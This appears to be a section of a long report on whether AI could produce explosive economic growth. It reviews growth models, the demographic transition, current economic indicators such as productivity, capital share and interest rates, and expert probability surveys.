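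Müller and colleagues also tested their model by fitting it to data ending in 1977, 1987 or 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what happened up to 40 years later. The common trend always grew a little more slowly than the median forecast, but stayed well within the expected range. Forecasts for individual countries were less successful. In the 1977 test, 57% of countries were in the lowest quarter of their predicted range after 20 years, when only 25% should have been. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were better. All of these tests covered one period of fairly steady frontier growth, so they show that extrapolation works when nothing fundamental changes.

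The other defence is that models of accelerating growth also assume their central mechanism. Roodman's model is less open to this criticism than Solow's, because fitting it to the data could have produced a zero or negative value for B. But the theory behind it assumes that population is accumulable, so Davidson doesn't treat such models as grounds for expecting acceleration this century unless advanced AI arrives. Models of AI-driven growth assume instead that machines can do the work of people.

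Neither kind of model can therefore answer the question alone. For the next 10 to 25 years, recent growth is the better starting point, because the data are good and simple forecasts have been reasonably accurate over that range. Davidson gives the longer history more weight in longer-range forecasts. That seems right, but no calculation determines how much more it should get in a forecast for 2100.

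### What an adequate model would need

To assess the question, a model would have to allow growth to slow, hold steady or accelerate, depending on measurable quantities. It would have to make technology depend on research by both people and machines, let the share of tasks that machines can do change over time, and put some output back into research, chips and AI systems. It would also have to allow the elasticity of substitution between tasks to be low enough, if the evidence supported it, for the remaining tasks to become bottlenecks. The model should also reproduce the acceleration in growth before about 1880 and the steadier growth since.

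Some older models fit the historical record well. Galor and Weil's 2000 model and Jones's 2001 model both produce accelerating growth while population responds to better technology. Birth rates then fall, in Jones's model because people become rich and in Galor and Weil's because technology is advancing quickly, and growth settles down. But Galor, Weil and Jones built these models to explain patterns that were already known, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The models also leave out machines that could replace researchers, which are the main reason to expect another acceleration.

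GATE, a model of AI and the economy that the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025, is the most direct attempt to do for AI what DICE does for climate change. In the model, investment in chips and AI research increases the computing power available for AI, which allows AI to do more tasks. This raises output, and people decide how much of it to reinvest. Unlike a Solow model with fixed technology growth, GATE can therefore show how an acceleration might begin and what might slow it down.

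GATE includes most of the necessary feedbacks, but it can't yet show whether an explosion is likely because its user has to specify how much computing power AI would need to do all human tasks, and nobody has measured that. The growth models discussed in earlier sections have the same weakness. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, for example, depend heavily on whether past automation trends continue or all machines start to improve as fast as computers. Choosing between those paths requires evidence about how quickly machines are improving and taking over tasks.

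## Why growth stopped accelerating

How far machines could speed up growth depends partly on why the earlier acceleration ended. If it ended because richer people had fewer children, machines that replace workers could restart it. If it ended because research became too hard, even a vast supply of machine researchers might not restart it. If growth instead rose in only one step, around the industrial revolution, there was no long acceleration to restart.

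### When births fell and growth levelled off

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997; final version 2000) dates the peak in fertility to 1871 in England and Wales and 1875 in Germany. In England, yearly births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the 20th century. French and American families had begun to shrink by the early 19th century, so 1880 is only a rough date for the rich countries as a group. *Fertility and Growth* (Galor, 2012) dates the start of the worldwide demographic transition to the end of the 19th century.

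American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since roughly 1870, almost exactly when British births began to fall. That is too early for the fall in births to have reduced the supply of inventors, because a child born in 1871 would not have become an engineer or scientist before about 1890. But Davidson finds that models of accelerating growth predict faster frontier growth than occurred from about 1900 onward. This is about a generation after births began to fall, which is a more plausible delay.

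World growth kept rising for another sixty years. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999), the working paper for the model Jones published in 2001, puts growth in world income per person at 3.1% a year in the 1960s, 2.1% in the 1970s and 1.3% in the 1980s. Population grew by 2% a year in the 1960s, so GWP grew by about 5%. Much of the delay was due to poorer countries, which were catching up with existing technology. Galor and Weil note that imported medicine also allowed these countries' populations to grow far faster than Europe's ever had. The end of acceleration at the frontier and the fall in world growth after the 1960s are therefore separate events, and the fall in European births can directly explain only the first.

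### Two models in which acceleration ends itself

In the models of Galor and Weil and of Jones, accelerating growth eventually leads people to have fewer children, which ends the acceleration without any outside event.

In Galor and Weil's model, parents divide their time between work and children, and they care about both how many children they have and how much those children will earn. While technology changes slowly, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling isn't worth the time. But a larger population has more ideas, and eventually technology changes so quickly that parents' knowledge goes out of date. Schooling then becomes worthwhile, and educated people improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable still.

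Faster progress affects births in two opposite ways. It raises incomes, which lets poor families spend more time raising children, and it makes education worthwhile, which means that each child takes up more time. Near subsistence the income effect is stronger, so population growth rises along with technology. Once families are comfortably above subsistence, they devote a fixed share of their time to children, and the number of children per parent is

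n = γ / (τ + κ · e)

where γ (gamma) is that share of time, τ (tau) is the time a child needs without any schooling, e is education and κ (kappa) is the time each unit of education takes. Suppose parents give 30% of their time to children and an unschooled child takes 15%. Each parent then has two children. Because the model gives every child only one parent, population doubles each generation. If education doubles the time a child takes, each parent has one child and population stays constant.

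The rise in English schooling fits this account. People born in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of school, compared with 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. This doesn't show that schooling caused families to shrink, because rising wages could have caused both.

In Galor and Weil's model, growth settles at a steady rate only if population stops growing. If population keeps growing, technology keeps accelerating, because the model assumes that ideas never get harder to find (β is zero). Galor and Weil add in a footnote that under Jones's 1995 research equation, growth can settle at a constant rate while population grows at a constant rate.

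Jones derives the fall in births from wages. Very poor people spend most of their time securing food, so a higher wage gives them more time for children. As wages keep rising, each hour with a child costs more lost income, and people choose to have fewer children. While higher incomes still support more people, the model produces accelerating growth if new ideas raise output by more than crowding on fixed land reduces it. The condition is

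λ/β > 1 − a

where a is labour's exponent in production and λ, as before, allows for duplicated research. Jones uses λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and a = 2/3, so the left side is 1.5 and the right side is a third. With these values, his simulated economy stays almost stagnant for thousands of years and then takes off.

Acceleration ends in this model because research needs people and births stop responding to output. This happens even though a β of 0.5 makes research far easier than modern estimates imply. In the main version, population eventually levels off, so growth in income per person gradually falls toward zero. It would settle at a steady positive rate only if population grew forever.

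The model does much worse on timing. When Jones adjusts it to match past population exactly, population growth peaks in 2025 and income growth in about 2125, whereas both actually peaked in the 1960s. The simulated world population levels off at more than 25 billion. The model shows how acceleration could end but doesn't explain why it ended when it did.

To match past population, Jones lets the share of output that goes to inventors vary over time. In the simulation, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the 20th century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, accumulated knowledge for 4, and the larger share going to inventors for 245. Jones attributes that larger share to better property rights, such as patents. Without the 20th-century increase, the industrial revolution in his simulation comes more than 300 years later.

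Jones inferred the factor of 245 by choosing whatever inventors' shares of output made the population figures fit, so it could reflect anything else that made people more inventive. But if better institutions did cause much of the past acceleration, that acceleration couldn't continue indefinitely, because inventors can't receive more than 100% of output.

### How hard research has to be

The threshold inequality for AI also applies to history. Growth accelerates when the exponents of all accumulable inputs, plus 1/β, sum to more than 1. The table gives a simplified calculation in which capital, people and education each have an exponent of 0.3, fixed land has the remaining 0.1, and research receives a constant share of output. "Before" and "after" refer to the point when higher output stopped leading to more people.

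| β | Sum before | Sum after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 2.22 | 1.92 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.13 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.43 |

If β is 4, the demographic transition lowers the sum from 1.15 to 0.85, which ends the acceleration. If β is 1.5, the sum stays above 1, so growth continues to accelerate, though more slowly. On these assumptions, the demographic explanation works only if β is between 2.5 and 10, because growth would never have accelerated if β were 10 or higher.

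The top row shows the β that corresponds to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the scale effect, B. This β is far below the 3 to 4 that economists find in modern American data. If both estimates of β are right, research has become much harder. Starting from the top row, the fall in births alone would have lowered B from 0.55 to 0.48, and an increase in β to 4 alone would have lowered it to 0.13. Together they lower B to −0.18, so in this calculation acceleration ends only if both changes happen.

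In practice, though, harder research alone could have made acceleration almost impossible to notice, because with B at 0.13, growth takes about 128 years to rise from 3% to 6%. The comparison with Roodman's 0.55 is also rough, since his estimate depends on uncertain ancient figures and on his assumption that a single smooth process produced them.

Davidson reaches a stronger conclusion from several growth models. He argues that if richer people had kept having more children, growth would have kept accelerating despite the observed difficulty of research. The table supports this for any β below 10. He also argues that the demographic transition would have ended acceleration even if diminishing returns to research had been much milder. The table supports this at a β of 3 but not at 1.5.

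The result at low β depends on how the model treats education. The table assumes that skills can keep accumulating after population stops responding to output. Davidson's analysis of Roodman's model doesn't include education as a separate input. If labour is instead a single input with an exponent of 0.6, and it stops responding to output entirely, the sum after the transition is 0.3 + 1/β. Acceleration then ends at any β above about 1.4, including 1.5.

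The input to research matters even more. Roodman assumes research uses a share of output, so a richer economy automatically does more of it, whereas in semi-endogenous models research uses people. If the number of researchers doesn't rise with output, higher output can't speed up technological progress, and the demographic transition ends acceleration at any β above zero.

These assumptions seem closer to the truth for rich countries over the long run. Years of schooling have levelled off, and most research spending pays for researchers, whose wages rise with the rest of the economy. But for much of the 20th century, rich countries turned higher output into more research by moving a growing share of workers into it. Davidson's conclusion therefore better explains why acceleration couldn't last than why it had stopped by 1900.

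### Weighing the explanations

Fewer births can only partly explain why growth stopped accelerating, because ideas must also have become harder to find. Otherwise, the rise in American research effort since the 1930s should have made growth accelerate despite smaller families.

Research difficulty alone could explain why growth stopped accelerating only if β rose sharply at about the right time. If β had always been about 4 and population had continued to respond to output, growth would still be accelerating slowly. Davidson accepts that β could have risen this way, but he thinks the demographic transition mattered more. He also points out that if research can become harder, it can become easier again.

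The one-step account needs no separate cause for the levelling-off. Davidson cites a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in which technology improves at a pace the model takes as given. At first, scarce land prevents better technology from raising incomes. Once technology is good enough, firms find it profitable to switch to methods that use less land, and growth rises. Growth stops rising when the switch is complete. This account fits the industrial surge, which was faster than Roodman's model predicted. World growth kept rising from 1500 to 1900, but Davidson notes that one slow step could look the same.

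The explanations differ less in their implications for AI than they first appear to. If machines could do everything that people and their skills contribute, the sum in the simplified calculation would return to its level before the transition. With β at 4, the sum would be 1.15, so growth would accelerate even if research had become much harder since the 18th century. Only a β above 10 would prevent this, and even the estimates for corn and soybeans are only 6 or 7. But harder research would make the acceleration slow, because B would be only 0.13.

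If growth rose in only one step, history has no example of the feedback that AI is supposed to restart, and the case for acceleration depends only on the models of automation.

Evidence on research before 1900 would help most in telling whether falling births or harder research stopped the acceleration. Historians could estimate β for the 18th and 19th centuries if they could count the people working to improve textiles, engines or crops and compare that number with the improvements they achieved. A value near 3 would mean that research was already hard while growth was accelerating, which would favour the demographic explanation. A value below 1 would suggest that harder research played a large part. The best test of the one-step account would be better population estimates for the farming era, since clear acceleration before 1500 would count against it.

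Comparisons between countries are a weak test of the demographic explanation, because countries use each other's ideas. Births fell early in France, but French firms could still use British, German and American ideas. Davidson quotes Jones's remark that Belgium's growth doesn't come mainly from ideas that Belgians invent. Even if the demographic explanation is right for the frontier as a whole, an early fall in births in one country would have had little effect on that country's growth.

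AI may eventually provide a more direct test by greatly increasing research effort while population growth slows. A lasting acceleration in technology would suggest that the supply of researchers had been the main limit. If technology sped up only a little, the cause would be harder to identify, because slow experiments or tasks that AI still couldn't do might have the same effect as a high β.

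## Whether acceleration is visible in present data

World output isn't accelerating. The IMF figures given at the start put growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, close to the average since 1900. But total growth could be among the last things to change, so economists also watch measures that might change sooner, such as the share of income that goes to the owners of machines.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus compiled the best-known list of such signs, looking for evidence that information technology was about to push growth sharply upward. His January 2017 manuscript of the paper sets out the model and results, using American data up to about 2015.

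### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus dates the singularity to the moment when growth passes 20% a year, somewhat below the threshold for explosive growth. In his model, information capital (computers and software) improves at a constant rate h, while labour grows slowly at rate n. Output growth is

growth of output = α · (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) · n

where α is capital's share of income. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If it is below 1, α falls toward zero and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce. If it is above 1, α rises toward 1, and growth approaches

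h + s · c · e^(h·t)

where s is the share of output that people save, c is a constant and t is time. The second term grows exponentially, so the growth rate keeps rising, as it does in Trammell and Korinek's case where machines do all production.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth looked fairly ordinary for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although workers' share of income fell toward zero. Growth passed 20% at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%, and he used present trends to estimate when capital's share would reach that level.

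| What should happen before a singularity | American record | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and hard to measure | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Failed | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
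| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Fell slowly relative to output | Failed | None |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Passed | More than a century away |
| Industries that use computers show unexplained productivity gains | No broad gains | Failed | None |

He also tested whether consumers shift their spending toward goods that become cheaper, which would have to happen for information goods to dominate consumption. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of budgets. Six information categories, including telephone and internet services, gained a larger share as their prices fell, but he found no consistent relationship within that group. The shift toward slower-improving goods reduced consumption growth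 by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

One of the failed tests, the ratio of capital to output, may have pointed in the wrong direction. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates Nordhaus's work, leaves this ratio out because automation could move it either way. Firms might install a lot of equipment before it raised output much, which would raise the ratio, but each dollar of equipment would later produce more and more, which would lower it. In the limiting case of Nordhaus's own model, the ratio falls because output per dollar of capital rises at rate h.

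*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (Nachtrieb, 2026), a preprint, looks for that rise in 75 years of American data and finds no sign of it, despite automation, computers and the internet. If new capital became 1% more productive each year, growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital in the model. Official statistics could therefore show whether AI differs from these earlier technologies, but perhaps not until the late 2030s.

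### The tests in 2026

The Stanford researchers track 12 American indicators every month, including three of Nordhaus's. They estimate how much each would vary by chance around its 2010 level. A reading in the top 20% of that range counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one in the top 5% as strong evidence. The grades in July 2026 were as follows.

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of all business capital |
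| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how little labour goes into making goods |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Six of the 12 indicators are above neutral, compared with the two or three expected by chance, but several of them overlap. The two indicators graded "strong" don't show acceleration either. Both have been rising steadily for a long time, and because the researchers compare each indicator with its 2010 level, a steady rise eventually earns a high grade.

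The two labour measures come closest to testing whether machines could soon build more machines by themselves. They show how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the product's whole supply chain. If machines built machines without any workers, that share would be 100%. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

### Productivity growth

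Productivity is the indicator most likely to encourage someone looking for acceleration. Batten calculates in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that American output per hour grew 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, well above its earlier trend.

The quarterly figures are too erratic to show whether productivity growth is still rising. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year before. For the fourth quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first gave an annual rate of 2.8%. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports a revised rate of 1.8%. The revised figure for all of 2025 is 2.1%. CME Group's *US*, a summary of the first release, gives 3.0% for 2024, so productivity growth slowed in 2025 even though spending on AI surged.

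The improvement also started too early for AI to be the obvious cause. It began within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly any firm had changed how it worked. Mason, in *At Barron's*, credits full employment instead. When workers are scarce and wages rise, firms have more reason to adopt labour-saving technology that already exists. American shops, for example, widely adopted barcode scanning and electronic payments in the 1990s, although neither was new. Mason cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that wages began to rise strongly before productivity did in both the 1920s and the 1990s. If Mason is right, AI could still raise productivity, but the timing would depend on the labour market.

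Even if all the improvement came from AI and lasted, growth of 2.7% a year would double output per hour in 26 years. That would be a welcome change from the 35 years it takes at 2%, but far from explosive growth.

### Spending on AI and output from using it

AI's effect on GDP is already large if we count what firms spend building it. S&P Global (2025) attributes 80% of the growth in American private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment, including power construction, software and research. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that American growth would have been only 0.1% in that period without investment in data centres and information processing technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

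These numbers measure spending on AI, not what AI produces. A new data centre adds to GDP in the year firms build it, even if nobody ever uses it. Gains from using AI would appear in productivity figures, as firms produce more with the same workers, but those figures show little sign of that yet. The calculations also overstate how much lower GDP would have been without the boom. Much of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Some of the money, builders and electricity would otherwise have gone to other projects.

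Investment raises growth only while it is increasing. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, this would be a rise from about 1.3% of GDP to 2.5%, which could add up to 1.3 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. If spending then stayed at the 2026 level, it would add nothing further to growth. If it doubled every year, it would reach about $12 trillion in 2030, or 40% of current American GDP.

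The spending is better evidence of what firms expect. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, and they infer from the size of the investment how large a productivity boom the firms are preparing for. But the investment could pay off without explosive growth. If the equipment bought in 2025 and 2026 lasted five years, the firms would need about $230 billion a year, less than 1% of American GDP, to recover its cost. They would need higher profits to give investors a return, but not profits so high that the economy would have to grow by 30% a year.

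### Capital's share of income

Capital's share has risen, as Nordhaus's test requires, and newer figures continue the trend. Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* reports that workers received 53.8% of output in the third quarter of 2025, down from an average of 55.6% this decade and the lowest share since official records began in 1947.

Nordhaus projected that capital's share would rise by 0.47 percentage points a year and reach 80% in 2100, which implies about 45% in 2025. The new figure, 46.2%, is slightly higher. At the same pace, the share would reach 80% in 2097, so a decade of rapid progress in AI has hardly changed his projected date.

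Even the recent fall in labour's share may be partly an accounting effect. Haver Analytics points out that the official measure includes customs duties in output, although this money goes to the government rather than workers or owners. Duties have risen steeply, which makes workers' share look smaller. After correcting for this, Haver Analytics finds no decline in labour's share in the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared. A rising capital share would be ambiguous anyway, because higher profit margins could cause it without automation.

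### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might reveal an expected acceleration years before it happened. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save. A common textbook formula includes both effects:

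r = ρ + x + θ · g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction and g is expected growth in consumption. θ (theta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3% if expected growth is 2%, and 31% if expected growth is 30%.

In the earlier post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. By July 2026, the Stanford researchers had raised their tracker's grade for the ten-year real rate from neutral to mild evidence of acceleration, though the rate was still not clearly outside its historical range.

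A ten-year interest rate contains little information about growth in the 2040s. It can also rise because governments borrow more or firms compete for money to build data centres, even if expectations of long-run growth haven't changed.

Low rates on longer loans are good evidence that investors don't regard an explosion as nearly certain, but are consistent with investors seeing a substantial chance of one. The table applies the same assumptions to a 30-year loan, in a scenario where investors think consumption will grow either by 2% a year throughout, or by 2% a year for 20 years and then 30% a year for ten.

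| Chance of the explosion | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| Certain | 11.1% |

A fixed repayment matters most to people whose incomes have stayed ordinary, so the interest rate on a loan mostly reflects the possibility that no growth explosion happens. A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the rate by only 0.3 percentage points, which would be very hard to distinguish from other influences on interest rates.

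Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If people expect more of the goods they already have, an extra dollar in the future is worth less to them, as the formula assumes. But if they expect new goods they will badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford them. Rates could then rise less than the formula implies, or even fall.

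### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Acceleration might appear first inside the companies that develop AI. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In the same month Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Anthropic's finding is a self-assessment, whereas the productivity and income figures come from government statistics.

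Both results are consistent with AI making a difference to research. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI leads to enough extra research to produce a further 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so the loop doubles the effect of the original improvement and then dies out. If each round produced 0.9 times the previous one, the total would be 10%. The process keeps itself going only if this ratio reaches 1. A loop can therefore be very useful well before it is self-sustaining, and a fairly small increase in its strength near that point would make a great difference.

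Research work could also have increased a lot without doubling the speed of research. If researchers duplicate one another's efforts enough that λ is one half, doubling the amount of work raises the speed by only 41%, and doubling the speed takes four times as much work.

### What GDP misses

GDP could fail to record an acceleration because it counts goods at what people pay for them. If someone gets free advice from an AI system instead of paying an accountant, measured output may fall even though that person is better off. Entirely new goods are also hard to measure because they have no earlier price for comparison.

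Nordhaus took this objection seriously but found limits to it. If computers were making other industries far more productive in ways statisticians missed, those industries would still show unexplained increases in output, and in his data they didn't. Poor measurement matters mainly for things consumers use directly.

Changes in accounting rules can also change how important technology appears to be. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, a study of American growth from 2002 to 2024, finds that treating the data firms collect for themselves as a capital asset raises the contribution of information technology to GDP growth by about a third. This is a substantial correction to the sources of growth, but far too small to raise growth from 3% to anywhere near 30%.

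Official statistics would have to be enormously wrong to hide a growth explosion. If output were really growing by 30% a year but recorded as growing by 3%, true output would be ten times the official figure within ten years. An error that large would be hard to miss in daily life. An unrecorded percentage point or two of growth from free and new goods is much easier to believe, and the Stanford researchers plan to add an indicator of such benefits.

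### What the absence of a signal shows

AI-driven production could grow very fast for some time before it noticeably affected world output, like a new growth mode in Hanson's scheme. Suppose it is 1% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. In the first year it adds about one percentage point to world growth, an increase that an ordinary boom could also cause.

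| Years from the start | AI-driven share of output | World growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% |
| 6 | 35% | 37% |
| 7 | 51% | 53% |

The fast sector makes up half the economy after about seven years. If it starts at 0.1% of output, this takes a little over ten years, and world growth stays below 4% for the first three. If it starts at 1% but doubles only every two years, it takes 14 to 15 years.

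The calculation assumes that the value of the sector's output doubles, which is much harder than doubling the number of chips or the amount of computing. If prices fall quickly and weak links elsewhere limit how much AI people can use, the sector's share may stay small. Investment by the five technology firms is roughly doubling this year and already exceeds 1% of American GDP, but it is a cost of producing AI, so it can't simply replace the sector's output in the table.

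Gradual acceleration would be even harder to see. With Roodman's B of 0.55 and a starting growth rate of 3%, growth rises by only about 0.05 percentage points in the first year and reaches 3.6% after a decade. The IMF's growth estimates for 2025 and 2026 differ by 0.4 points, so a few years of data can't distinguish this path from steady growth.

A longer period without acceleration is more informative. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter argues that fast or slow periods tend to persist for a few doublings of output. Given about 40 years of relative stagnation, the commenter would move Roodman's projected date for the explosion back by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter also thinks Nordhaus used too little data from too short a period to rule out an earlier change.

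On the yearly doubling path, world growth passes 5% about four years before it passes 30%. Growth of about 3% in 2026 therefore makes an explosion before 2030 very unlikely, but it is compatible with one in the 2040s, because the sector that would drive it might still be too small to affect the total.

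## How likely acceleration is, and what that implies for explosive growth

Few researchers have estimated the probability of explosive growth this century. Published estimates range from about 10% to 50%, while economists' growth forecasts imply a far lower probability. These figures differ partly because some assume that advanced AI arrives, while others account for the chance that it doesn't.

### The stated probabilities

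Davidson puts the chance that GWP grows by more than 30% a year this century above 10%. He gets this lower limit by multiplying two others, a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. His best guesses, in an appendix, are about three times the 10% figure. They refer to growth in world income per person, which will differ little from GWP growth once population levels off.

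| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | None | About 30% |
| The same | AI can do any remote job by 2080 | About 60% |
| The same | No such AI by 2080 | About 2% |
| No explosion, but growth above 5% for more than 20 years, starting before 2100 | None | About 8% |
| No such increase, and average growth of 1.5–5% | None | About 25% |
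| No such increase, and average growth below 1.5% | None | About 40% |

Davidson's four unconditional figures add up to 103% because he rounded them. He warns that on another day he might have put the chance of explosive growth at 15% or at 60%. He is confident only that explosive, roughly steady and slowing growth each deserve a probability above 10%. In his shorter summary, he also gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years, or grow by about 1.4% a year.

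Later papers have confused Davidson's overall chance of explosive growth with his chance given sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, report that he gives explosive growth a 30% chance if such AI is developed. In his appendix, 30% is the overall chance, and the chance given such AI is 60%.

They put the odds of both widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, present this as a 50% chance of explosive growth if AI can broadly replace human labour. But if the chance of both is 50%, the chance of explosive growth given automation must be higher, unless automation is certain. If the chance of automation is 70%, the chance of explosive growth given automation is about 71%.

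The events also differ in length. Erdil and Besiroglu count a single year in which GWP is more than 30% above its previous peak, while Davidson's appendix requires growth above 30% for more than ten years. This difference could explain some of the gap between his 30% probability and their 50%.

### Why 30% growth looks impossible in the 2018 survey

In 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a survey of growth experts nominated by their peers, which Davidson describes in detail. The experts forecast average growth in world income per person up to 2100. Each gave a median and four other percentiles, the highest being the rate they thought growth had a 90% chance of staying below. The combined answers fit a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points.

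On that curve, 30% is about 25 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of a result at least that high is about 1 in 10^137. This number comes from the shape of the curve, because the experts weren't asked about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. An expert who thought explosive growth had a 9% chance could have given the same answers as one who thought it impossible. Davidson thinks it unlikely that any of them gave it such a high chance, because no expert's 90th percentile was above 6%, and he suspects that they would all have put the chance well below 1%.

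The experts were also forecasting average growth over many decades, which may rise only a little if growth explodes late in the century. An example would be an 80-year period in which growth is 2% a year until a burst of 30% at the end.

| Years of 30% growth | Average over 80 years | Standard deviations above the survey mean | Chance of an average this high on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
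| 1 | 2.3% | 0.2 | 41% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 1.3 | 9% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 80 | 30% | 24.9 | About 1 in 10^137 |

A five-year explosion would therefore leave the average within the range the experts considered realistic. Their forecasts are evidence against a long explosion, especially one that starts early, but the figure of 25 standard deviations applies only if the economy grows by 30% a year for the whole period.

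The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. They saw growth data for the 20th century, but nothing about the longer acceleration or AI. People also tend to make their forecast ranges too narrow. Warnings and practice questions like the ones in this survey only partly correct that.

Davidson still considers the survey the most compelling evidence that conventional forecasting offers against explosive growth. The experts could allow for a break in the trend, which the standard models don't, and that is a good reason to take their low forecasts seriously. But the survey doesn't show how they would have answered if asked to assume that machines could do most work.

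### What forecasters expect if AI advances rapidly

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put that question to 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast American GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave an overall forecast first, then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

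In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Research that now takes years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth for 2045–2049.

| Group | Overall forecast | With rapid AI progress | 10th to 90th percentile with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
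| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

No group's forecast was close to 30%. The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some thought very rapid progress could hold growth back by causing social unrest or driving many people out of work.

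This is stronger evidence against explosive growth than the 2018 survey, because the forecasters assumed very capable AI and still expected growth with historical precedent. The American economy, for instance, grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. But this survey displayed historical growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues think they may have pulled the forecasts toward past rates.

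The sample also has weaknesses. Only two of the 69 participants came from the group of especially well-known economists the researchers had invited, and the participants were younger and less cited than the invited economists as a whole. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, nonetheless calls the participants leading economists. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

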